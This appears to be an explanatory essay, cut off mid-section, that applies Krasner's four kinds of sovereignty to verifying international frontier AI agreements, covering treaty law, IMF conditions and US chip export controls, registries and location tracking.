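# Which kinds of state sovereignty would frontier AI verification require giving up?

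## What sovereignty means and when a state gives it up

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations they perform. The size of a training run is commonly measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. An international agreement on frontier AI might cap that number, forbid certain kinds of training, or require safety tests before a model's release.

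Verification is any process by which the parties to such an agreement check whether the others comply. For frontier AI, it could mean counting chips as they move between countries, monitoring how the chips are used, sending inspectors into data centres, or testing the models themselves. Governments want proof because a state that stops training while its rival secretly continues ends up worse off than if neither had signed. Any check involves an inspected state, whose compliance is in question, and a verifying party, the state or international body that does the checking.

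Inspected states commonly object that the checks violate their sovereignty. This objection is hard to judge as stated because people use "sovereignty" to mean several different things, and a measure that damages one of them may leave the others intact or even improve them.

### Four kinds of sovereignty

In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguished four current meanings of "sovereignty". They rest on a difference between authority, which is a right to act that others acknowledge, and control, which is the ability to make something happen, by force if necessary. For example, customs officers have the authority to search lorries, but the customs service lacks control over smuggling if it can't search enough of them to stop it.

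**Domestic sovereignty** refers to the authority structures within a state and their ability to control behaviour there. It was the main concern of the classic theorists Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who wrote during religious wars and wanted a government that everyone would accept. A failed state has neither an accepted government nor an effective one.

**Interdependence sovereignty** is a state's ability, rather than its right, to control what crosses its borders, such as goods, people, money and data. When commentators complain that globalisation has eroded sovereignty, they usually mean that governments can no longer stop these flows, since hardly anyone disputes their right to try.

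**International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states as an independent equal that can make treaties freely. It concerns authority alone, so a government that cannot police its own capital can still hold a seat at the United Nations.

**Westphalian sovereignty** is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory and institutions. It is named after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, although Krasner argues that the peace had almost nothing to do with the idea. He came to prefer "Vattelian" because the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel made the principle explicit more than a century after the peace. Scholars generally class this kind of sovereignty under authority. Robert Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, called it only partly about authority, which seems right because foreign advisers who run a ministry from behind the scenes, with no legal right to do so, also breach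 it.

A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another. During the Cold War, other states recognised Poland and signed treaties with it, so it had international legal sovereignty. But it lacked Westphalian sovereignty, because the Soviet Union dictated its domestic institutions and policies. For a time, the Polish minister of defence was a marshal in the Soviet army. Somalia's government in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, yet Krasner counts the country's Westphalian sovereignty as intact for as long as no outsider tried to shape its authority structures.

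### How autonomy gets compromised

Krasner uses "autonomy" to mean Westphalian sovereignty, the absence of outside authority within a state's borders. He classifies the ways of compromising it by whether the state entered the arrangement freely, expecting to gain, and whether each side's conduct depends on what the other side does.

| Mode | Does the state enter freely? | Does each side's conduct depend on the other's? | Example |
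|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Yes | No | European Convention on Human Rights |
| Contract | Yes | Yes | A loan that gives lenders a say over the borrower's budget |
| Coercion | No | Yes | Sanctions against South Africa to end apartheid |
| Imposition | No | No | Soviet control of Poland's institutions |

A convention can change a state's domestic practices. The European human rights system has an international court whose rulings bind national authorities, and the system's decisions led Belgium and Germany to adopt new detention practices and Sweden to adopt new trial procedures. But Sweden would still have its reasons for treating defendants fairly if Greece stopped doing so.

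Arms control works differently. Krasner (2000), in *Power and Constraint*, classed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, an agreement to end nuclear test explosions, as a contract. If the United States honoured it and others cheated, Krasner wrote, the United States would be worse off than if it had never signed. On this view, the main problem with arms control was that it was hard to monitor, and the limits on American freedom of action mattered less. An agreement to hold back frontier AI would have the same structure, because each party would give up something valuable on condition that its rivals did too. Without some means of checking, each would have little assurance that the others had complied.

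A state that agrees to verification by contract lets outsiders in and gets a change in someone else's behaviour in return. Krasner explains American membership of the World Trade Organization this way. Other countries would have hesitated to bargain with a partner strong enough to break its promises at will, so the United States accepted dispute panels whose jurisdiction it cannot refuse.

The line between contract and coercion is less clear than it looks in the table. A powerful state, or a group of them, can sometimes remove the option of keeping things as they are, so that the target is better off signing than refusing but worse off than before the offer. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this "go it alone" power. Krasner treats a signature obtained that way as coercion, even though it looks voluntary on paper.

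### Changing a policy and admitting an outsider

Many treaties leave a state's autonomy intact. In Krasner's account, this is true of an agreement that obliges a state only to change some part of its foreign policy, and of one that changes a domestic policy and has no other consequences. An agreement reduces autonomy when it subjects domestic institutions and personnel to outside influence, or sets up institutions that reach across national boundaries.

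The history of lending to governments illustrates the difference. Renaissance bankers charged rulers high interest and put up with frequent defaults, but rulers kept control of their treasuries. Nineteenth-century lenders wanted more security. After Greece lost a war with Turkey in 1897 and its finances collapsed, it accepted a commission with one member from each of the major powers. The commission had absolute control over the revenues it chose to service the debt, including the customs of Piraeus and the state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards. Binding arbitration settled its disputes with Greek agencies. One member of the Greek parliament argued that the arrangement suspended the country's independence. In the Ottoman Empire, foreign bondholders controlled a separate tax administration that had more than eight thousand employees by 1912.

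A state that promises to repay a loan makes a different kind of concession from one that admits a foreign commission to its customs house to secure the debt. Similarly, suppose a treaty required each government to ban AI training runs above a certain number of FLOP. The national legislature would pass the ban and national officials would enforce it, so the treaty would change the state's policy but not its institutions. If the treaty also gave foreign inspectors a right to enter data centres, outsiders would gain a new power on the state's territory. A limit and the method of checking it should therefore be judged separately, and a government may accept the limit but object to how it is checked.

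Krasner's distinction is less helpful for the many forms of verification that fall between these two cases. Krasner lists oversight of domestic policy among the concessions through which borrowers lost their autonomy, but oversight can involve very little. A foreign agency that only receives an annual report on a country's chip stocks cannot tell anyone in that country what to do, whereas one that can demand entry or insist that a regulator change its procedures can. It seems reasonable to say that a state gives up little Westphalian sovereignty by being observed, and that it gives up more as the observer gains the right to demand more.

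### Does consent settle the matter?

Lawyers answer this complaint by saying that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and so cannot lose it that way. The classic authority is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and the canal's director of traffic turned the ship away under the German neutrality orders. The ship took the Danish straits instead and lost thirteen days in all.

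Under Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles, Germany had to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that a neutral state's right to refuse contraband was an essential part of its sovereignty, and that it could not have renounced this right in advance. The Court disagreed. It accepted that such a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but declined to call that an abandonment of sovereignty, since "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

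The judgment gives sovereignty more weight than that line suggests. The Court called Germany's duty an important limitation and accepted that such a limitation is a reason to read a doubtful clause narrowly, but it found nothing doubtful in Article 380. Walther Schücking (1923), the German judge on the bench, dissented and relied more heavily on the narrow reading, arguing that an exceptional right over another state's territory should limit that state's sovereignty as little as possible. On either approach, vague wording favours the host state, so the drafters of a right of inspection would have to specify what the inspectors may do.

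The case is also an awkward example of free consent, because the victors of the First World War had dictated the Treaty of Versailles to Germany. The Court's principle is easier to accept for a treaty that a state could have declined.

Hans Blix, who later directed the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites, held both positions. In a 1970 book, he wrote that voluntary treaty obligations express a state's sovereignty and do not limit it, but he also compared sovereignty to a bundle of competencies and granted that treaty limits "nibble at" the bundle. In *Who Killed Sovereignty?* (1996), the legal scholar Antonio Perez noted that the political scientists Michael Ross Fowler and Julie Marie Bunck had quoted Blix in support of two rival theories. In what Fowler and Bunck call the "chunk" theory, a state has sovereignty in full or not at all. In the "basket"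 theory, sovereignty is a collection of rights and duties that varies from state to state. Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty fit the basket theory.

The international lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes went further than the Court. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995) they argued that sovereignty now consists in "membership in reasonably good standing" in the international regimes through which states run their common affairs, rather than in freedom to act independently. If they are right, a state gains sovereignty by joining a verification regime and loses some by staying out. They also thought that most treaty breaches come from limited capability, unclear terms or low priority, and few from deliberate cheating, so they trusted continuous review and discussion more than punishment.

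This idea has some merit, especially for states that care about their reputation with trading partners. But Perez thought it was poorly suited to conflicts over fundamental values. In the case of North Korea's attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, Perez thought the old language of obligation and breach was as necessary as the new language of managing non-compliance. Perez also objected to the role that the Chayeses gave to experts. The Chayeses wanted international organisations to shield the responsible national agencies from their own government's central foreign-policy authorities. To remain in good standing, a state would then have to accept outside influence over who answers to whom inside it, which is very close to what Krasner means by a compromise of autonomy.

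Krasner's position is consistent with the Court's principle but goes further. International legal sovereignty is compatible with any agreement that a state makes without coercion. A state can use that freedom to give up some of its Westphalian sovereignty, as the members of the European Union did when they created the European Court of Justice by treaty. Consent shows that the state remained a free and equal party, but not who has authority inside the state afterwards. The Court addressed the first issue and Krasner the second, which is usually what worries a government that invokes sovereignty against inspections.

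### Criticism of the four kinds

In *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, Daniel Philpott (2001) welcomes the typology as the most thorough that any scholar had offered, but disputes a good part of it. He denies that interdependence sovereignty is a form of sovereignty, because it involves "mere power" and no constitutional authority. That objection is sound for a purely legal theory, but the category is too useful to drop when discussing AI. Chips and data cross borders, and a government that cannot track them has a problem whether or not that counts as a loss of sovereignty.

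The categories also overlap. Krasner concedes that a state which cannot keep illegal drugs out will probably struggle to regulate their use at home, so a loss of interdependence sovereignty brings some loss of domestic sovereignty. Writers applying these categories to AI policy have run into the same difficulty. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) places European "sovereign cloud" projects under interdependence sovereignty because they keep data inside the European Union. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) treats the European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act mainly as a gain in Westphalian sovereignty, because the act would put sensitive data beyond the reach of American and Chinese law. Both readings are defensible, since the first concerns where the data goes and the second concerns which foreign government can demand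 it.

Huynh's account of Malaysia shows why distinguishing the kinds of sovereignty is still useful, since one policy can strengthen one kind and weaken another. Malaysia hosts data centres run by both American and Chinese companies. This strengthens its interdependence sovereignty by giving it an alternative if either country threatens to cut off access. But it also exposes data on Malaysian soil to the laws of two foreign powers, which somewhat weakens its Westphalian sovereignty.

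Philpott's more damaging complaint is that Krasner can show that an arrangement compromises autonomy but has no way of measuring by how much, and some of the compromises Krasner lists are slight. Most human rights conventions have weak enforcement or none. Even the foreign debt commissions differed widely. The Greek one consisted entirely of foreign representatives, whereas Serbia's, set up in 1895, had four Serbian members, one German and one French.

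Philpott also accuses Krasner of selecting cases where states gave way and passing over the far more numerous ones where they did not. This matters for frontier AI because many of Krasner's examples are small, indebted or defeated states. The United States, as Krasner himself wrote in 2000, is better able than any other country to exclude outside authority. Greece admitted a foreign commission in the nineteenth century, but that is poor evidence of what the United States or China would admit.

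Sovereignty can also be divided in other ways. Brookings (2017) sorts the American debate over joining the League of Nations into authority, autonomy and influence. Authority concerns whether membership was compatible with the constitution, autonomy whether it would narrow the country's freedom of action, and influence whether it would help or hinder the country in practice. Influence has no obvious place among Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty. It matters for any state deciding whether to join an AI agreement, but it concerns what the state gets in return for its concessions, and the state can't weigh that until it knows what the concessions are.

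### Five questions for any measure

A verification measure can be tested by asking one question about each of Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty, and a fifth about a burden that is easily mistaken for a loss of sovereignty.

1. Does an outsider gain authority inside the state? (Westphalian sovereignty)
2. Does the state lose control of what crosses its borders? (interdependence sovereignty)
3. Does the state's power to regulate at home fall or rise? (domestic sovereignty)
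4. Does the measure affect the state's recognition, or its freedom to consent? (international legal sovereignty)
5. What secrets does the measure expose?

The first and third questions are the most likely to be confused. The first concerns what foreigners may do on the state's territory, and the third concerns what the government itself can do there. A single measure can weaken the state on the first and strengthen it on the third. If a treaty leads a government to set up an inspectorate for its own data centres, and foreign officials then gain a right to check the inspectorate's work, the government has more power over its companies, but outsiders have some power over the government. The test only partly supplies Philpott's missing yardstick, because it shows the direction of a change better than its size. The size depends on whether the outsider may only watch, or may also enter or give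 orders, and on how easily the state can end the arrangement.

The fifth question is about information exposure, meaning the secrets a verifying party may learn beyond whether the rules are being followed. In a data centre, these could include the design of an unreleased model, the identity of military customers, or weaknesses in the building's security. Losing such secrets can do great harm, but it is not a loss of sovereignty, because a spy who copies a model gains no authority over anyone. A state can also give up a great deal of authority while revealing little, for example by granting a veto over training runs to a foreign official who might learn almost nothing about how the models work.

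Exposure and loss of authority also have different remedies. Engineers can reduce exposure by covering equipment or by building instruments that report only yes or no. Reducing the authority granted by a right of entry requires the parties to rewrite the treaty. A government may find it more comfortable to object in the name of sovereignty than to admit that it has something to hide, so its real concern may be exposure.

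Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are a good test case. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions to the loans. European governments, which expected to borrow, resisted these conditions when the IMF was founded, but the United States had the money and eventually prevailed. The IMF's directors accepted the principle in 1950, and its members wrote it into the Articles of Agreement in 1969. Krasner records that over the following decades the conditions covered food and fuel subsidies, the number of government employees, energy prices, and taxes on beer and cigarettes.

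Whether a loan condition gives an outsider authority within the borrowing state depends on the condition. A budget deficit target changes a policy, but the borrower's own ministry decides how to meet it. International lenders have also tried to reshape domestic institutions, backed particular agencies within borrowing governments, and placed their own staff in key offices. In those cases, an outsider gains authority and the state loses some of its Westphalian sovereignty.

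Interdependence sovereignty changes little. Some loan conditions concern exchange rates and trade, so a government may have to lower a tariff it would rather keep. But it still runs its own customs service, which the Greek government of 1898 did not fully do. Domestic sovereignty can weaken or strengthen. The borrower has less freedom to set its own taxes and subsidies, but if the reforms work, it may get better at collecting the taxes it has. In 1997 the World Bank, whose loans carry similar conditions, called rebuilding state effectiveness an urgent priority for sub-Saharan Africa.

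A state that borrows from the IMF keeps its international recognition and signs the agreement voluntarily. Krasner, in *Sovereignty*, therefore classes IMF conditions as cooperative violations, along with the European human rights system, and separates them from the minority-rights rules that the victors forced on new states after 1918. A government with only a few weeks of foreign currency left might not feel free to refuse, but the IMF did not usually cause the shortage.

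A borrower also gives up secrecy when it shows the lender its accounts, and the lender may learn how low its reserves are before investors do. If the figures leaked, they could set off a run on the currency. The Fund can guard against that by keeping them confidential, but this would not change its say over the borrower's budget.

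## Tracking AI chips across borders

A government that wants to check compliance with a limit on AI training first needs to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many buildings. The verifying party would locate each chip at some starting point, such as the factory, and then make sure it stays under observation.

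The effect on sovereignty depends mostly on who keeps the record of where the chips are. Most of the practical evidence comes from the United States, which already tracks some chips abroad through its export rules. But American officials wrote those rules to keep chips away from Chinese companies, and a treaty between equals would need different ones.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Companies such as the American firm Nvidia design AI chips and hire other companies to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC's factories are therefore a convenient place to start counting chips, provided that TSMC knows who its customers are. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million TSMC chips.

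The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. Under a rule it introduced in January 2025, a factory or packaging company must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome this presumption, all of which depend on the status of the chip's designer or packager. Companies apply to BIS for approved status, and the factory checks that status before it ships the chips.

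The next step is export. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this chain to a Senate hearing in December 2026. The exporter may therefore be one of these manufacturers rather than Nvidia. If the destination requires a licence, the exporter tells BIS what it is sending, to whom and for what purpose.

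A registry would record the chip's serial number, owner and address at this point. No international registry of this kind exists. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, using information from exporters and licence holders. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department would not have to keep one.

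Data centre operators also have duties once the chips are running. A BIS rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, the threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

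Records are most likely to fail at resale. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then received billions of dollars in financing and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. A registry that tracked chips by serial number would have shown those chips arriving, but not who was renting them.

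The November rule is meant to close this gap. Reselling chips within the same country or changing their use can now require an American licence, even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase.

A tracking system also needs records of disposal, because shredded and smuggled chips both stop responding and so look the same in a database. The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes would require a report to BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. Owners who scrap old chips would need some way to prove it, perhaps by sending the remains to an approved recycler or having an official watch the destruction.

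### Locating a chip by signal delay

The verifying party cannot rely on owners to report honestly, so it needs a way to check registry entries. Inspectors can visit and count the chips, or the chips can transmit their own location. The second approach uses attestation, in which hardware or software produces a signed, tamper-evident statement of what it is or what it has run.

In a location check, a server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

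maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the round trip to the chip takes 10 milliseconds, which gives the signal at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip must be within about 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter, since cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A careful verifier would use the 1,500 km limit, because a cheat could send the signal by radio, which is faster than fibre.

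A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, because a cheat cannot speed up the reply. Since a cheat can deliberately delay it, a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away.

How useful this is depends on geography. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hong Kong. But the Chinese city of Kunming is only about 1,300 km from Bangkok, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Bangkok could have come from either China or Thailand. To exclude Kunming, the reply would have to arrive within about 8.5 milliseconds. Adding more servers helps, because the chip must be within range of every server that receives a fast reply.

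The main weakness is that the check depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A computer in Singapore could sign the replies while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. The check needs no physical access, though, and may reveal only a chip's general location, so the inspected state exposes little.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the basic tracking technique on Nvidia H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's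 representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But in December 2025 it announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

The technique is less certain to work against a government. A smuggler wants to resell working chips, but a state can assign a laboratory to take them apart. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the right standard is hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. That is sensible, but someone would have to inspect the chips for those signs, so verification would again require physical access.

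### Who keeps the record

Very different political arrangements can use the same registry entry and location check. The table applies the five questions from the previous section to three such arrangements.

| | Registry kept by each state | Registry shared by treaty | Tracking imposed by the exporting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence sovereignty | Stronger | Control stays, but others learn what crosses the border | Exporter can block some of the importer's trade |
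| Domestic sovereignty | Stronger | Stronger if the treaty requires a national registry | Mixed, since local companies also answer to a foreign regulator |
| Westphalian sovereignty | Unchanged | Small loss if a joint body can demand corrections | Reduced |
| International legal sovereignty | Unchanged | Unchanged | Recognition unchanged, but the importing state may never have consented |
| Information exposure | None abroad | Size and rough location of chip stocks | Locations, owners and customers |

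A government runs a national registry without foreign involvement, requiring everyone on its territory who holds advanced chips to register them and report sales, moves and disposals. Singapore shows why a government might want one. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore's authorities are investigating possible false declarations over server purchases, and that its Home Affairs ministry says American agencies did little to help despite repeated requests. A government that knew which chips had entered and left would depend less on foreign police for that information. But a national registry cannot verify a treaty by itself, because other states would have to trust its contents.

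A treaty could require states to share their chip registries. The New START nuclear arms treaty is a precedent. Under it, the United States and Russia gave each missile a unique identifier and exchanged data on their forces twice a year, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Under a chip treaty, each state would keep control over which chips enter, but other states would also know what had crossed its border.

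A state could avoid some of the exposure by reporting totals by region and handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the list's contents, but it would no longer match the list if anyone altered an entry. Other parties could then ask to see a random sample of entries. This would keep most of the list secret, although a state might still refuse to include chips that its military uses.

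Tracking by the exporting state is more intrusive. Under the November 2026 rule, one Malaysian company may need the US government's permission to sell chips to another Malaysian company. American rules also require chip importers in China to police other users there. The Bureau of Industry and Security has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case since January 2026. As the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Chinese importer must vet its own customers and stop prohibited ones from using the chips remotely.

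The buyer agrees to these conditions, but the government whose territory they apply to may have had no say. As far as the companies are concerned, defenders of this arrangement can reasonably say that a seller is free to attach conditions and a buyer is free to refuse them, though there are few other places to buy comparable chips. The loss of Westphalian sovereignty is real but limited, because American officials gain no power to force their way into a Malaysian building. Their main threat is to refuse further sales and penalise the companies involved.

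### End-use checks in China

American officials have long visited foreign buyers to check that licensed goods are where they should be. In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters setting out terms for these "end-use checks". The Americans send their requests to the ministry, and Chinese officials arrange the visits and accompany them, so China keeps control over foreign officials' access to its companies' premises. The ministry also issues statements certifying the buyer and the intended use for many licensed goods.

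The ministry could also prevent a check by delaying the visit indefinitely. In October 2022 the United States introduced a rule allowing tighter restrictions on companies whose governments prevent checks, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Under a BIS timetable, if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would begin putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List, which usually means that exporters need a licence and often cannot get one.

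In December 2022, BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after the Chinese government cooperated and BIS completed on-site checks of them. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because the Russian government had continued to prevent such checks.

This partly answers Philpott's complaint that Krasner's evidence comes mostly from states that gave in. China is a major power, and it let American officials in when its companies would otherwise have lost access to American goods. However, its agreement in 2004 looks more like a contract than its cooperation in 2022 does. By 2022 the United States had removed the option of carrying on as before, which is what Gruber meant by "go it alone" power. The checks were also modest, since Chinese officials escorted visitors to particular companies, so they don't show that China would accept a permanent count of all its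 chips.

### The dispute over the H20

China reacted differently to the possibility of tracking inside the chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to meet American export rules. The United States blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and statements by American experts that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

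Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later it published a statement arguing against any kill switches or built-in backdoors. The episode shows that China was suspicious of the H20, but the regulator did not publish evidence that the chip contained a tracker.

The complaint combined three concerns. A hidden tracker would send data out of China without the government's knowledge, which would weaken its interdependence sovereignty. A kill switch controlled from abroad would be a much larger intrusion. Spying through the chip would expose information rather than reduce sovereignty. An agreement could address the first concern by making the location check public, letting Chinese engineers examine the code and placing some of the servers under Chinese control. None of these measures was on offer in 2025.

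Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it avoids the worst of these problems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area). Companies may still be free to install a kill switch voluntarily, which is unlikely to reassure a foreign government.

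### Conditions on data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have accepted more intrusive conditions on their data centres. Both depend on American chips to build the large AI facilities they want. American officials worried that Chinese companies would get the chips or access to them.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment as it strengthened its ties with American partners. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding security assurance agreement, which the two companies had worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Later that year BIS created a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security, report regularly and accept on-site reviews by American officials.

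Later arrangements were larger and more political. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to align its national security regulations more closely with America's, including protections against diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements.

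In Krasner's terms, the Emirati promise to change regulations leaves autonomy intact, but on-site reviews and a say over whose equipment a company may install reduce it. The Gulf governments agreed to this openly and received a great deal in return, so it is a clear case of what he calls a contract. The arrangement is also one-sided, since no Emirati official may inspect a data centre in Virginia.

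### American rules and bills in late 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the current approach of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule restricts remote access by Chinese companies and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Data centres that already sell significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system but the government never enforced.

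Companies with American headquarters don't need a licence to receive chips in the five countries if the exporter files reports. Garekar writes that this would create a two-tier system in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies.

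BIS will also watch for foreign governments that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. A government in Southeast Asia can avoid these penalties by enforcing American restrictions at home. It remains free to refuse, so it formally keeps its international legal sovereignty, but the United States has raised the risk of refusing without negotiating with it.

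The Chip Security Act is not yet law. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations (formal statements by companies, not hardware attestation) and location trackers as possible mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would choose among them.

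Congressional leaders plan to attach the bill to the annual defence act, along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). McGuire expects Congress to pass all three bills by the end of the year.

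### Does tracking entrench American dominance?

The Chinese government sees these measures as part of a contest. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that it condemned the three bills in July. Outside China, DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would create the impression of growing American government control over exported AI technology. The concern is that the United States would learn where everyone else's chips are and decide who may use them, while revealing nothing about its own.

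This is largely right as a description of current policy. McGuire supports stronger controls partly because he considers an American lead in AI critical. Even Scher and Thiergart, who want international agreements, observe that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, which leaves fewer governments to persuade. Governments left without chips may not see that concentration as an advantage.

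But the objection applies much less to a reciprocal registry than to tracking by the exporter. The United States would have to declare the chips in Texas and Virginia on the same terms as China declared those in Guizhou, and the registry would list Huawei's chips alongside Nvidia's. If the parties ran it jointly, no government alone could alter an entry or cut off another's access. Rehman suggests that records collected under the Chip Security Act could later help to verify a treaty. They might be a useful starting point, but they would cover only exported chips, and other governments would want to check them independently.

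A shared registry would not make access to chips more equal. The United States could still refuse to sell advanced chips, and its allies would still make most of them. That power comes from export licensing and control of the supply chain, so it exists with or without a registry. A state that wanted guaranteed supplies would have to negotiate for them separately.

Persuading the United States to accept reciprocity is harder, because it can already impose tracking on others. Its bargaining position may not last. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate production is getting shorter. American export rules also give the United States little information about chips that China designs and makes for itself. As China makes more of them, Washington would gain more from a registry that included them.

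## Monitoring how chips are used from a distance

A registry can show that a data centre holds 20,000 chips, but not whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. To find that out without staff on site, a verifying party needs another source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible sources into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap network links, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

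The technical layers raise harder questions about sovereignty because they may put foreign equipment or foreign-approved software into a state's data centres. How intrusive they need to be depends largely on where the agreement sets its limit.

### How many chips it takes to break a limit

The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

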